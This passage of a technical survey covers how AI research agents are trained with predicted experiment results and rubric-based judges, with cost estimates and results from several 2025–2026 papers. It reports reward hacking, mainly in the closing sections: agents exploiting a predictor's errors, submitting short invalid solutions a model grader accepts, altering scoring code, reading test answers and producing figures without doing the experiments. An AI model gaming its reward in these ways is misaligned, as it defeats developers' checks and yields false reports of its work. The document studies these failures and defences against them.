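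ForeCritic had a somewhat better test, because only one of its ten MLE-Dojo tasks was in its training data. On 91 pairs of programs from those tasks, judged in both orders, it was right 70.3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without reasoning, was right 63.7% of the time, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. Reversing the order of the programs also changed ForeCritic's answer in about a quarter of the pairs. Still, its accuracy was close to the 71.5% it reached on new programs for known tasks, so at least some of what it learned probably applies to other Kaggle-style problems. There is no such evidence for research tasks like improving the training of a language model.

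### When collecting runs pays for itself

A trained predictor saves compute only if it replaces more live running time than it took to create. For MLE-World, AIDE's 8-hour searches give a rough estimate of the time needed to collect the training runs. They averaged 144.9 programs in 6.65 hours, or 165 seconds per program. At that rate, the 757,186 collected runs would have taken about 34,750 hours, or $95,000 on H100s at $2.74 an hour. Training the predictor took another 342 GPU-hours.

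With thresholds, the search method that revises one program repeatedly saved 4.26 hours of live runs per 12-hour search. The number of searches needed to break even is therefore

$$\frac{34{,}750 + 342}{4.26} \approx 8{,}200$$

or about 480 for each of the 17 tasks. This leaves out the value of better final scores and the cost of generating extra candidates. It also assumes that the developer can use the GPU for something else while the agent isn't running experiments. A developer who already has suitable logs from earlier work would need only about 80 searches to recover the training cost.

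Collecting runs specially for each task would be hard to justify at the 320 rollouts per task assumed earlier. If each rollout ran as many programs as one of AIDE's 8-hour searches, the rollouts themselves would produce about 46,000 runs, slightly more than Ko and colleagues collected per task, so the predictor would be ready at about the time training on that task ended. Fewer runs might be enough. A version that learned from about a fifth as many programs per task matched 62.8% of outputs on a separate test. Using that many programs would lower the break-even point to around 90 searches per task if the predictor saved as much time, but a less accurate predictor probably wouldn't.

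ForeCritic needs far fewer runs because each program can appear in many pairs. Fifty programs for the same task make up to 1,225 pairs. Zheng and colleagues selected their 895 programs from 1,329 working ones. If we assume, for illustration, that each of the 1,329 took an hour to run, collection and training would take about 1,360 GPU-hours. The three agents saved between 41 and 54 minutes per task, so ForeCritic would save as much time as it used after roughly 1,500 to 2,000 searches. Including the time spent on failed runs would raise that number.

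Longer experiments increase the collection cost and the savings by the same factor, so the break-even number of searches stays about the same, but the developer has to spend much more before saving anything. If each of MLE-World's 757,186 runs took one H100-hour, collecting them would cost $2.1 million. At 65 hours each, the average for the language model experiments mentioned at the start, the total would be about $135 million. For experiments of that size, a developer would have to train on a few thousand results at most, or rely on a general language model and a few small trial runs.

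## Using predicted results as the training reward

Using predictions as the training reward removes the final live run that checks a search agent's work. When the predictor scores a program too high, training makes the agent more likely to write similar programs, so over many updates the agent tends to learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

### Why training finds a predictor's mistakes

Robotics researchers have seen this happen, because robots often learn in simulators that are themselves trained models. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators that were accurate on held-out recordings of a walking robot but useless for training one. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so the simulators had no falls to learn from. At most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall, while the same control policies fell in all 80 test episodes. The failed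 policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy that worked.

A research agent in training can drift in the same way. The accuracy of MLE-World and ForeCritic was measured on programs that existing agents wrote, and both predictors did worse on less familiar material. An agent that trains for hundreds of updates will write programs that its earlier versions did not write and that were not in the predictor's training data.

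*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average real score of an agent $\pi$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its average predicted score. The predictor is exploitable if there are two possible agents with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi)$$

so that training on predictions can prefer the worse one. The paper proves that in a large enough set of possible agents such a pair always exists, unless the predictor ranks all of them correctly or gives them all the same score. This doesn't tell a developer how much worse the second agent is, or whether training would ever reach it.

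### A predictor that overrates one kind of program

Suppose an agent solves a task with decision trees half the time and neural networks the other half. Trees actually score 0.60 on average and networks 0.55. The predictor is accurate for trees but scores every network 0.10 too high, so its average prediction for networks is 0.65.

In a group with four networks and four trees, the mean predicted score is 0.625. Without dividing by the standard deviation, each network gets an advantage of +0.025 and each tree gets −0.025. Live scores would reverse these signs. Only errors that differ within a group affect the update. If all eight rollouts used networks, the error would cancel because it would raise the group's mean as much as each score.

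With nothing to hold it back, the agent would eventually write only networks. Many versions of GRPO add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a simple model of that penalty, training multiplies the odds of choosing a network by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the networks' lead in the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.04$:

| Reward used in training | Share of networks | Average predicted score | Average real score |
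|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Predicted scores | 78% | 0.639 | 0.561 |
| Live scores | 22% | 0.611 | 0.589 |

A developer who watched only the training reward would see it rise while the agent got worse. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar result for agents trained by talking to a simulated user. When the simulated user varied little, the training reward kept rising, but the agent got worse at helping a user played by a different model. Making the simulated user more random lowered the training reward but made the agent more robust.

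To find the error, the developer can run some programs live and compare the predictor's average error on trees with its average error on networks. Suppose that the error on a single program has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2, partly because the results themselves vary by chance. If a share $f$ of the live runs are networks, an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level takes about

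$$n = \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2 f(1-f)}$$

live runs. For a difference of 0.10:

| Share of networks | Live runs needed | Updates, at eight live runs each | GPU-hours, at six hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 126 | 16 | 756 |
| 10% | 349 | 44 | 2,094 |
| 1% | 3,168 | 396 | 19,008 |

Detecting an error half as large takes four times as many runs. The developer also has to think of comparing trees with networks, and checking 20 such distinctions without more false alarms would roughly double the number of runs. Random live runs are a poor way to find the error when the overrated programs are rare, and by the time those programs are common, training has already shifted towards them.

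### Correcting predictions with live runs

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar et al., 2026) describes WMRL, which trains agents mostly on predicted results but keeps a small number of live runs. Each update uses eight groups of eight rollouts, and each rollout has up to four turns. In most groups, a predictor replaces the sandbox. It generates the feedback the agent would have received, such as an error message, and a score for the usual advantage formula.

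The predictor is a copy of the starting model with no further training. It checks each program in eight ways, for example whether the packages exist, whether the code refers to real columns in the data, and whether it will finish in time. Seven of the checks look for failures, and a predicted failure caps the score. The eighth rates the solution's quality. The predictor is prompted to assume that code works unless it can point to a line that will certainly fail.

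Yang and colleagues write a predicted score as

$$\hat{r} = r + b + \xi$$

where $r$ is the live score, $b$ is the predictor's systematic error on that program (its bias), and $\xi$ is random noise. To measure the errors, they also run about 10% of the groups live. (With eight groups per update and at least one of them live, the share should be at least 12.5%.) They use these live scores in two ways:

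1. They fit a curve that converts predicted scores into live ones. The curve must never fall as the predicted score rises. It first applies after 200 pairs of predicted and live scores, and they refit it after every 64 new pairs.
2. They give a live group more weight in the update than a predicted one. The weight starts at about 2 and rises when the corrected predictions get less accurate, up to a limit of 4.

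In the example with trees and networks, the curve can correct only part of the error. It can't score networks below trees, because networks have the higher predicted score, so at best it gives both 0.575. That stops the shift towards networks, but the agent can then learn that trees are better only from live groups. One live group with a weight of 2, alongside seven predicted groups, supplies two-ninths of the update, so the agent learns the right preference at less than a quarter of the normal speed. Weighting without the curve would fail here, because seven predicted groups outweigh one live group even at the maximum weight of 4.

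Yang and colleagues also prove bounds on how far the agent can remain from the best possible average score $J^*$ after $T$ updates. Training on predictions alone gives

$$J^* - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \le \left(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{4}\right)^T\Delta_0 + O(M^2B^2) + O(\gamma V_{WM})$$

The first term is the initial gap $\Delta_0$, which shrinks with every update at a rate that depends on the step size $\gamma$ and a constant $\mu$. The second comes from bias, where $B$ is the largest bias on any program and $M$ limits how strongly one rollout can push the model. It contains neither $T$ nor $\gamma$, so more training can't remove it. The third comes from $V_{WM}$, the variance of the update from a predicted group. With both corrections, the last two terms become

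$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{M^2B^2}{1+T/T_0}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\gamma V_{WM}}{1+V_{WM}/V_E}\right)$$

where $V_E$ is the variance from a live group and $T_0$ depends on how quickly the curve becomes accurate. ($\tilde{O}$ also hides logarithmic factors.) The effect of bias now fades as live scores accumulate.

The proof needs two strong assumptions. One is that an agent below the best possible score can always improve through small changes, so it never gets stuck. The other is that the predictor's bias depends only on a program's real score. A predictor that overrates networks breaks this assumption, because a tree and a network with the same real score get different predictions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of error that an agent is most likely to learn to exploit during training.

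A more direct remedy is to retrain the predictor on the programs whose results it mispredicted. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned poses that made a simulated box jump into its hands. The researchers ran that policy on the real robot and retrained the simulator on the results, and the box stopped jumping. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) builds this correction into training by pairing the simulator with an opponent that searches for the policy whose real and predicted values differ most. For research agents, either approach would require actually running code chosen because the predictor gets its results wrong. WMRL keeps its predictor fixed throughout training.

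### What training on predictions achieved

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 45 competitions from MLE-Dojo. They tested them on 14 others and on 60 tasks from DSBench, a separate benchmark that also draws on Kaggle. Scores are average leaderboard percentiles over eight attempts per task:

| Training | GPU-hours (4B) | MLE-Dojo | DSBench | GPU-hours (9B) | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
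|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Live runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | – | 13.5 | 25.3 | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| WMRL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

WMRL used less than a third of the compute of live training. Even uncorrected predictions gave 56% to 71% of the improvement from live training, so the agents didn't exploit the predictor badly enough to ruin the run. Of the two corrections, the curve helped more, adding 2.2 to 2.8 points to the uncorrected mixture on its own, while weighting added 0.9 to 1.7.

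WMRL beat live training, which is odd because its predictions are meant to match the live score. One possible reason is that the predictor gives different scores to programs that would all fail live, so the agent can still learn from a group of failures. The difference could also be due to chance, since the table doesn't show the spread across repeated training runs. The safer conclusion is that WMRL did about as well as live training with much less compute.

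The live groups added surprisingly little compute, only 17 and 19 GPU-hours, or 2% to 3% of what replacing every live run had saved. Probably only the final program in each rollout ran live, and the predictor handled the earlier turns.

In *DSWorld*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) also trained a data science agent on predictions. Their system runs quick steps, such as inspecting a table, and predicts the results of slow ones. Training on 105 MLE-Dojo tasks was about 14 times as fast as with live runs, and the results were slightly worse. But training lasted only ten updates, which gave the agent little time to find weaknesses in the predictor.

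The DSWorld predictor was right 95.0% of the time about whether code would run, but only 51.8% of the time about which of two programs would score higher. An agent trained with these predictions as its reward can learn to write working code, which is much of what a weak agent needs, but it would learn very little about which methods are better.

### Learned substitutes for execution in software training

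Software agents have gone through longer training of this kind. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the containers in which such agents normally run code with two language models. One predicts what a command would print, and the other predicts the final test report and whether the solution passes. An ordinary sandbox still handles reading and editing files.

Training a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate rollouts from this system raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.0%. Reinforcement learning also raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 25.6% to 30.0%. Using predicted rewards saves infrastructure, but the paper has no run with live rewards from the same starting point, so we can't tell how much quality is lost by using predictions.

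The predictor of test results was right about 75% of the time, and 22% of the solutions it accepted were wrong. Training was still stable, probably because the predictor wrote out its reasoning before each prediction. When Sun and colleagues used a version that skipped the reasoning, the agent began submitting short, invalid solutions that the predictor accepted after about 20 updates. In a separate comparison on a smaller training set, reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

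These predictors could also read the tests that the solution had to pass and a correct fix for the bug, which was hidden from the agent. A research predictor wouldn't have this help. Comparing a solution with a known answer is much easier than estimating how well a new training method will work.

A predictor that helps an agent search may still be a bad reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two predictors that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was steady when one was used as the reward but collapsed with the other. Picking the best attempt only requires scoring a correct one highest, but GRPO-style training uses every score in the group. The predictor that failed as a reward was worse at separating successes from failures overall, and its stated confidence was about three times as far from its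 actual accuracy as the other's.

Their final predictor avoided these problems. In these runs the agent's commands still ran live, and only the source of the final reward changed. The table averages four benchmarks that Shum and colleagues used in addition to SWE-bench Verified:

| Final reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Live tests | 25.5% |
| Predicted score | 25.9% |
| Both | 27.7% |
| A poorly calibrated predictor | 14.5% |

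The combined reward is the predicted score, plus 1 if the tests pass. A passing attempt therefore never gets less than a failing one, and the prediction only ranks attempts with the same test result. On SWE-bench Verified, training with this reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for live tests alone. The combined reward protects the agent from most of the predictor's mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the number of live runs.

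### Experiments that last for hours

No published work seems to have used a predictor to train an agent on experiments that take hours. Yang and colleagues chose the smallest competitions in each category and stopped live runs after 20 minutes. Software tests usually take only seconds or minutes. MLE-World and ForeCritic were used only to guide searches, not to train agents.

WMRL would save more compute with longer experiments, up to a limit. If one group in eight runs live, WMRL can cut execution compute by at most a factor of eight. With six-hour experiments on one GPU each, a live group of eight experiments would still take 48 GPU-hours per update, compared with 384 if all eight groups ran live.

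The live group would also make training wait for slow rollouts again. A developer could update on predictions immediately and apply the live scores when they arrive. But if each update takes ten minutes, 36 updates would pass before the first six-hour result arrived. In SWE-World, a weak predictor misled the agent within about 20 updates.

### Results that surprise the predictor

A predictor learns from past experiments, so it will probably miss the unusual results that matter most in research. Underrating a good candidate does more lasting harm in training than in search, where only that candidate is lost, because training also makes the agent less likely to try anything similar.

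Live runs can partly make up for this, because a real success raises an unusual program's advantage more than a mistaken prediction lowers it. Suppose that ordinary programs score 0.5, while an unusual one really scores 0.9 but is predicted to score 0.4. Its advantage is about +0.35 in a live group and −0.09 in a predicted one. If one group in eight is live, the average update slightly favors the unusual program when live groups have a weight of 2, but works against it when they have a weight of 1.

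That average means little for a very rare idea. If one rollout in 1,000 contains the idea, 200 updates of 64 rollouts each would produce it about 13 times, and there is an 18% chance that none of the rollouts containing it would be in a live group.

The developer can improve the odds by choosing live runs deliberately. Lee and colleagues recommend sending uncertain decisions to a live run, and one of Ko and colleagues' search methods favors uncertain programs because the predictor may have underrated them. But their measure reflects doubt about the type of error, so the predictor could confidently give a new idea in clean code a badly wrong score. The developer might find more of these cases by measuring how far a program is from the predictor's training data, as the robot audit did. Some live runs should still be random, to catch mistakes that no measure of uncertainty reveals.

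Yang and colleagues argue that WMRL already adapts to unpredictable tasks, because live groups gain weight when predictions are poor and training moves back towards ordinary GRPO. However, if only one group in eight is live, the weight limit of 4 means that live runs supply at most 36% of the update. For research whose results are hard to predict, a developer would have to run more groups live and lose much of the saving.

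## Grading open-ended research work

WMRL uses live scores to correct its predictions, but a live score can also favor the worse of two pieces of work. Luck may have decided the result, or the grader may measure only part of what the developer wants. Graders for research tasks range from fixed formulas to expert opinion:

| Grader | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Metric on hidden data | Final test runs, with repeats if results are noisy | Everything except the measured quantity |
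| Thresholds on a metric | The same, plus choosing sensible thresholds | Differences between neighbouring thresholds |
| Agreement with a published result | Rerunning the agent's code and finding a reliable reference | A valid result that differs from the paper, or a better method |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) applied by a model | Writing the rubric, then many model calls per attempt | Merits that the rubric leaves out and errors that the model overlooks |
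| Expert judgement | Up to many hours of skilled work per attempt | Details that nobody has time to check |

Graders lower in the table cover more of what researchers do, but their scores are harder to check. Unlike a rubric, a metric also gives full credit to a good method that nobody expected.

### Why a metric needs repeated runs

Suppose that one training method is better than another by $\delta$ on average, and that results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a grader runs each method $n$ times and compares the averages, it ranks them correctly with probability

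$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Runs of each method | Correct ranking, real difference 0.5 | Correct ranking, real difference 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 4 | 92% | 76% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 92% |

Detecting a difference half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many runs. If a final test run takes one H100-hour, at $2.74 an hour, testing each of 320 rollouts once costs about $880. Testing each rollout four times costs about $3,500, and testing each sixteen times costs about $14,000.

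Training can tolerate some wrong rankings because random errors in different groups partly cancel. Repeating the final test is most useful when it is short compared with the rest of the rollout. Three extra half-hour runs add 25% to a six-hour rollout, but if the whole task is one large training run, repeating it three times quadruples the compute. New random seeds also don't help much if the test set is tiny, since every run is scored on the same few examples.

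### Partial credit for unfinished work

On a hard task, most rollouts in a group may fail and get the same score. Zhou and colleagues avoid this in SandMLE by adding up rewards for several milestones. The reward includes up to 0.1 for using the required reasoning tags, depending on the share of steps that use them. With full marks for that, the totals are:

| Best milestone reached | Total reward |
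|---|---|
| No valid predictions | 0.1 |
| Valid predictions | 0.4 |
| Median threshold | 0.5 |
| Bronze | 0.7 |
| Silver | 0.9 |
| Gold | 1.0 |

These weights affect how much risk the agent learns to take. A cautious plan that always ends just above the median earns 0.5, and an ambitious plan that reaches silver half the time and otherwise produces nothing valid earns the same on average.

Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with one that paid 0.1 for the tags and 0.9 for gold, with nothing in between. The numbers of medals in 22 real competitions were:

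| Model size | Untrained | Gold-only reward | Milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The paper describes the models trained with the gold-only reward as regressing, but they won exactly as many medals as the untrained models. Training seems to have achieved little because rollouts rarely reached gold. The comparison supports giving some partial credit, but it doesn't show that these reward weights are good. Rewarding only bronze, or rewarding in proportion to the score, might work just as well, but Zhou and colleagues tested neither.

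Yang and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one Kaggle task at a time, give partial credit even to programs that crash:

1. A separate copy of the original model, which never changes during training, reads the agent's program and inserts print statements. These report progress such as importing libraries, loading data, building a model, training it and running it on the test data.
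2. The environment runs the program.
3. If the program produces no valid submission, its reward is −10, plus 0.1 for each expected message in the output.
4. If the submission is valid, the real score replaces this reward.

A program that loads the data and then crashes gets −9.8. One that completes all five stages but saves its predictions in the wrong place gets −9.5. Scores for working solutions are generally between −1 and 1, so partial credit is seldom as high. Exceptions can occur on tasks where a lower score is better, because the reward is then the negated score. On one such task, submissions from the untrained model had an average error of 11.48. A submission with that error would earn −11.48, less than a program that crashed on its first line.

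The model that inserts the messages has to be separate from the agent. Otherwise, training would reward the agent for printing "loaded data" without loading anything. The agent could presumably still print such a line itself, because the grader only searches the output, but it would gain at most half a point.

Yang and colleagues show results for three tasks. Average scores rose faster with partial credit, and training runs without it more often failed to find any valid solution.

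### PaperBench and the labour of writing rubrics

Some research has no single number to maximise. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without the original code. OpenAI ran the project and wrote each grading rubric with one of the replicated paper's authors, which took several weeks per rubric. If that meant three full-time weeks at $100 an hour, a rubric would cost $12,000, six times the top of the usual price range for a whole training task.

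Each rubric is a tree of requirements. The root might be that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Its branches divide this into smaller requirements, down to criteria that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each of these criteria, and every larger requirement gets the weighted average of the scores below it. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these criteria in total, or about 416 per paper.

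The criteria cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Before grading, the benchmark runs the submission on a fresh machine, so results the agent typed into a file earlier don't count as reproduced. A script that simply prints the paper's numbers could still pass the criteria about results, because the judge can't see most of the source code when it checks them, but the script should fail the criteria about code.

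Expert grading took tens of hours per attempt, so OpenAI built a judge based on its o3-mini model, which cost about $66 per attempt to run. The judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against expert verdicts, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. Random errors largely cancel out over 416 criteria, but a consistent tendency to accept code that looks right would still inflate the score.

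Grading 320 rollouts at $66 each would cost about $21,000, or 24 times as much as an H100-hour for each rollout. A lighter version of PaperBench grades only the code, which reduces the cost to about $10 per rollout. But o1's scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark, so reading the code was a poor substitute for running it.

PaperBench is now mainly of historical interest as a test of agents, the best of which scored 21% in April 2025. It was also designed as a benchmark, and each rubric took several weeks of work, which would be hard to repeat for hundreds of training tasks.

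### How Replica grades a missing figure

A language model writes the rubrics for Replica, the set of tasks on which Falck and colleagues trained Faraday. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds graphs of results in 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. It makes each task by removing one graph, and the researchers check every task by hand. This gave them 242 training tasks from machine learning and 68 test tasks from applications of AI to other sciences.

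The agent gets the rest of the paper, the missing figure's caption, internet access and an hour on a seventh of an H200 GPU. It must run real experiments and submit a figure with a written explanation. Its instructions forbid downloading the original paper or using code written for that paper.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. This keeps the rubric focused on the paper's claim and away from details such as the range of an axis. The judge gives five scores between 0 and 1 and averages them:

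- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and compute
- whether it followed the rules and reported honestly

One task comes from a paper on LSTMs, an older type of neural network with a memory. The paper claims that extra connections called peepholes help the network learn precise timing. One rubric criterion is whether the agent's experiment tests this claim. An agent gets 0 if it trains the network only with peepholes or only without them, and 0.5 if it trains both versions but leaves out some of the peepholes. For full marks, it must build both versions correctly and compare them at several time intervals.

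The judge is Codex, running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes in the agent's workspace, where it can rerun the code, and it gets the original figure and a complete record of the rollout. The five scores count equally, so a zero for honesty lowers the total by at most 0.2. The rubrics that Falck and colleagues print therefore also give fabricated results a zero in other categories.

A judge's score for the same work varies from one reading to the next, just as an experiment's result varies between runs. Falck and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores within a group of rollouts came from the judge and how much came from differences between the rollouts. Averaging three judgements made with a task-specific rubric was about as reliable as averaging eight made with a general prompt. They used a single judgement for the first three quarters of training and the average of three for the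 last quarter.

In that last quarter, the judge also assigned credit to individual turns. Suppose a rollout has three turns of equal length and the judge weights them 3, 2 and 1. The system rescales the weights to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so that they average 1. If the rollout's advantage is +0.4, its turns get +0.6, +0.4 and +0.2. In a below-average rollout, turns with higher weights are penalised more. When Falck and colleagues removed the weights late in training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 updates. Weighting turns may address the problem of having one score for hundreds of steps, but it relies on the judge to recognise which steps mattered.

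### Whether the judge agrees with experts

Falck and colleagues chose ten tasks on which the rubric judge and a judge with a general prompt disagreed strongly. Nineteen people with a PhD or working towards one supplied 76 rankings of six rollouts each. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$:

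| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| General judge, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| General judge and an expert | 0.15 | 58% |

When the two judges ordered a pair differently, experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109). The evidence that the rubric makes the judge more consistent is therefore much better than the evidence that it makes the judge more accurate. Consistency is useful in training, but an agent can learn to exploit a consistent error. (Agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher, since these ten were disputed cases.)

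In another study, experts compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex on rollouts where the rubric judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both. They ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases, versus about 14 expected by chance. A large gap in the judge's scores therefore usually reflects a difference experts also care about.

Each ranking cost £150 before bonuses and covered three or six rollouts, or £25 to £50 per rollout. At that price, having experts rank all of Faraday's roughly 52,700 training rollouts once would have cost £1.3 million to £2.6 million, so experts are affordable for checking a grader but not for grading every rollout.

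### What Faraday gained from training

Before training, the Qwen model behind Faraday was the weakest agent Falck and colleagues tested. Afterwards, Faraday's average score on the test tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's, and it beat both on 60% of those tasks. On the training tasks, it beat both 73% of the time.

The judge that measured this improvement also supplied the training reward, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. One experiment suggests that this doesn't fully explain the improvement. Claude rewrote Codex's instructions 24 times with access to the judge's feedback, and Codex's scores hardly improved. If Faraday's lead came from a few features that the judge rewards, the rewritten instructions should have closed more of the gap.

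### Training on rubric scores for reports and plans

Other researchers also train on rubric scores, mostly for work that needs no experiments. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a method that several of them build on, uses a weighted average. In the notation of *Dr.Credit* (2026), the reward for answer $\hat{a}$ to question $q$ is

$$r_{\text{rubric}}(q,\hat{a}) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(q,\hat{a})}{\sum_k w_k}$$

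where $s_k$ is a model's score from 0 to 1 on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. An answer that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 gets $4/6$, or 0.67. GRPO then compares this number with the rest of the group as usual.

Most of these projects train "deep research" agents, which search for information and write long reports. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and sufficient searching. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples beat models trained on about ten times as many. *RubricEM* (2026) also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, assigning credit to separate stages of the work, and reports that the model wrote strong long-form answers.

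These results are encouraging for literature reviews but less so for experiments. A judge can read an entire review, but an experiment may look sound in the write-up and still have a bug in its data processing.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) comes closer to experimental research by scoring research plans. Scoring a plan takes no GPU time for experiments, but a rubric can only assess whether the plan is sensible, not whether it works. The prompt includes instructions not to claim experimental results or praise the plan, either of which could sway a judge that has only the text.

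Rubrics also depend on the model that writes them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a judge applied each of 200 criteria for software tasks five times. Its verdict changed on 2 of the 100 criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and on 9 of the 100 that Qwen3-32B wrote. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) finds that one model's rubrics tend to be consistent with each other but differ a lot from another model's. It also warns that a bad enough rubric is worse than none. A developer could guard against these problems by training on one model's rubrics and testing on another's.

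### Reward hacking in research tasks

Research tasks give an agent many ways to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) attributes this to the large number of possible actions, the vague objectives and the broad permissions that agents need to do the work.

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) distinguishes between two ways an agent can cheat: changing the code that calculates the score and using test data during training. A developer can prevent changes to the scoring code from affecting the reward by recalculating the score with a clean copy of the evaluator outside the agent's workspace. Comparing that score with the one the agent reported also reveals the tampering. Neither step detects a model that has trained on the test answers, because an unmodified evaluator will give it a high score too. The developer has to keep those answers where the agent can't read them or record which files the agent opens.

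Some shortcuts are in the data. *BAITBENCH* plants one in each of three tabular tasks. In one task, records about the same entity appear in both the training and test sets, and in another the two sets contain near-duplicates. The third task asks for a classifier although the data has no useful signal. An agent can exploit overlapping data without touching the grader, and may not notice that it has done so.

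Barber and Denain's interviewees described agents that searched for a published solution or looked at later versions of a repository, where the bug was already fixed. But models had become better at avoiding such tricks over the previous year.

Yang and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. The task was to pick out the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment. The metric, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two phrases share by the number that appear in either, so "love this" and "really love this" score 2/3. The agent wrote this formula into its program and used it to search each test tweet for a phrase, without training a model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the limited feedback, since a small model struggles even to load the training data correctly. But the grader worked as intended, and a practical engineer might also use simple search if it scored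 well. A developer who wants the agent to practise machine learning could set the baseline at the score of the best simple rule.

Falck and colleagues found agents that produced the right sort of figure without doing the experiment behind it. One figure tests whether agents discovered by an evolutionary search also work well with other models. The best attempt by Claude or Codex used a hand-written agent in place of a discovered one and skipped the search. In a task about a Minecraft-playing agent that learns skills by exploring, Claude supplied a ready-made set of skills. A grader that compared only the final figures might have accepted both. (These examples come from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so they don't show how common such shortcuts are.)

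Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole rollout after it ends may discourage reward hacking, because the agent has no fixed test to exploit. This may help, but the agent can still exploit the judge's weaknesses. In SWE-World, agents learned to submit short, invalid solutions because the model grading them accepted them.

### Whether novelty and judgement can be scored

Replication is easier to grade than original research because there is a published result to compare with, which is partly why Falck and colleagues chose it. Earlier projects had models grade whole papers in the style of peer review, which Falck and colleagues consider noisy and hard to check against any right answer.

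Falck and colleagues also tried to test something closer to innovation by making 20 variations on existing tasks. Half kept the paper's claim but changed the data, and half changed the claim, usually to its opposite. The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19 of the 20. But reversing a true claim normally produces a false one. For example, one original figure shows that Adam, a widely used optimizer, can become unstable without a particular correction, and the variation claims that the correction is unnecessary. A careful experiment should contradict the reversed claim, so an agent could score well by bending the experiment to support it. The rubrics can give credit for reporting a disagreement honestly, but the researchers did not check the judge against experts on these tasks.

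A program can partly check whether an idea is new by searching earlier papers for it. The search doesn't measure whether the idea is good, and most new ideas aren't. If the benefit shows up in a short experiment, a metric on hidden data can measure it without anyone having to define novelty. But if the benefit appears only at large scale, or after other researchers have built on the idea for years, the score comes too late to train the agent that proposed it.

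Some forms of judgement take less effort to grade because a builder can create situations with known answers. In a dataset with no signal, the right decision is to stop and report that nothing predicts the label. In a task with a deliberately broken evaluation, the grader could reward a correct description of the fault and give no credit for a high score. Such tasks would teach habits that ordinary leaderboards discourage. The builder would need to mix them with ordinary tasks, or the agent might learn to report a fault every time.

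A builder can't plant a correct answer to whether a question is worth asking, so grading that depends on expert opinion. Experts in the Replica study put only 65% of pairs in the same order, even with the original figure in front of them. If each pair has a correct order and experts make independent mistakes, this implies that each expert is right about 77% of the time. A majority vote of five experts would then be right 92% of the time, at a cost of £750 for six rollouts. But experts in the same field have read the same papers and share many assumptions, so they may all undervalue the same unusual idea, and a larger panel wouldn't correct that.

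## The engineers who build the tasks

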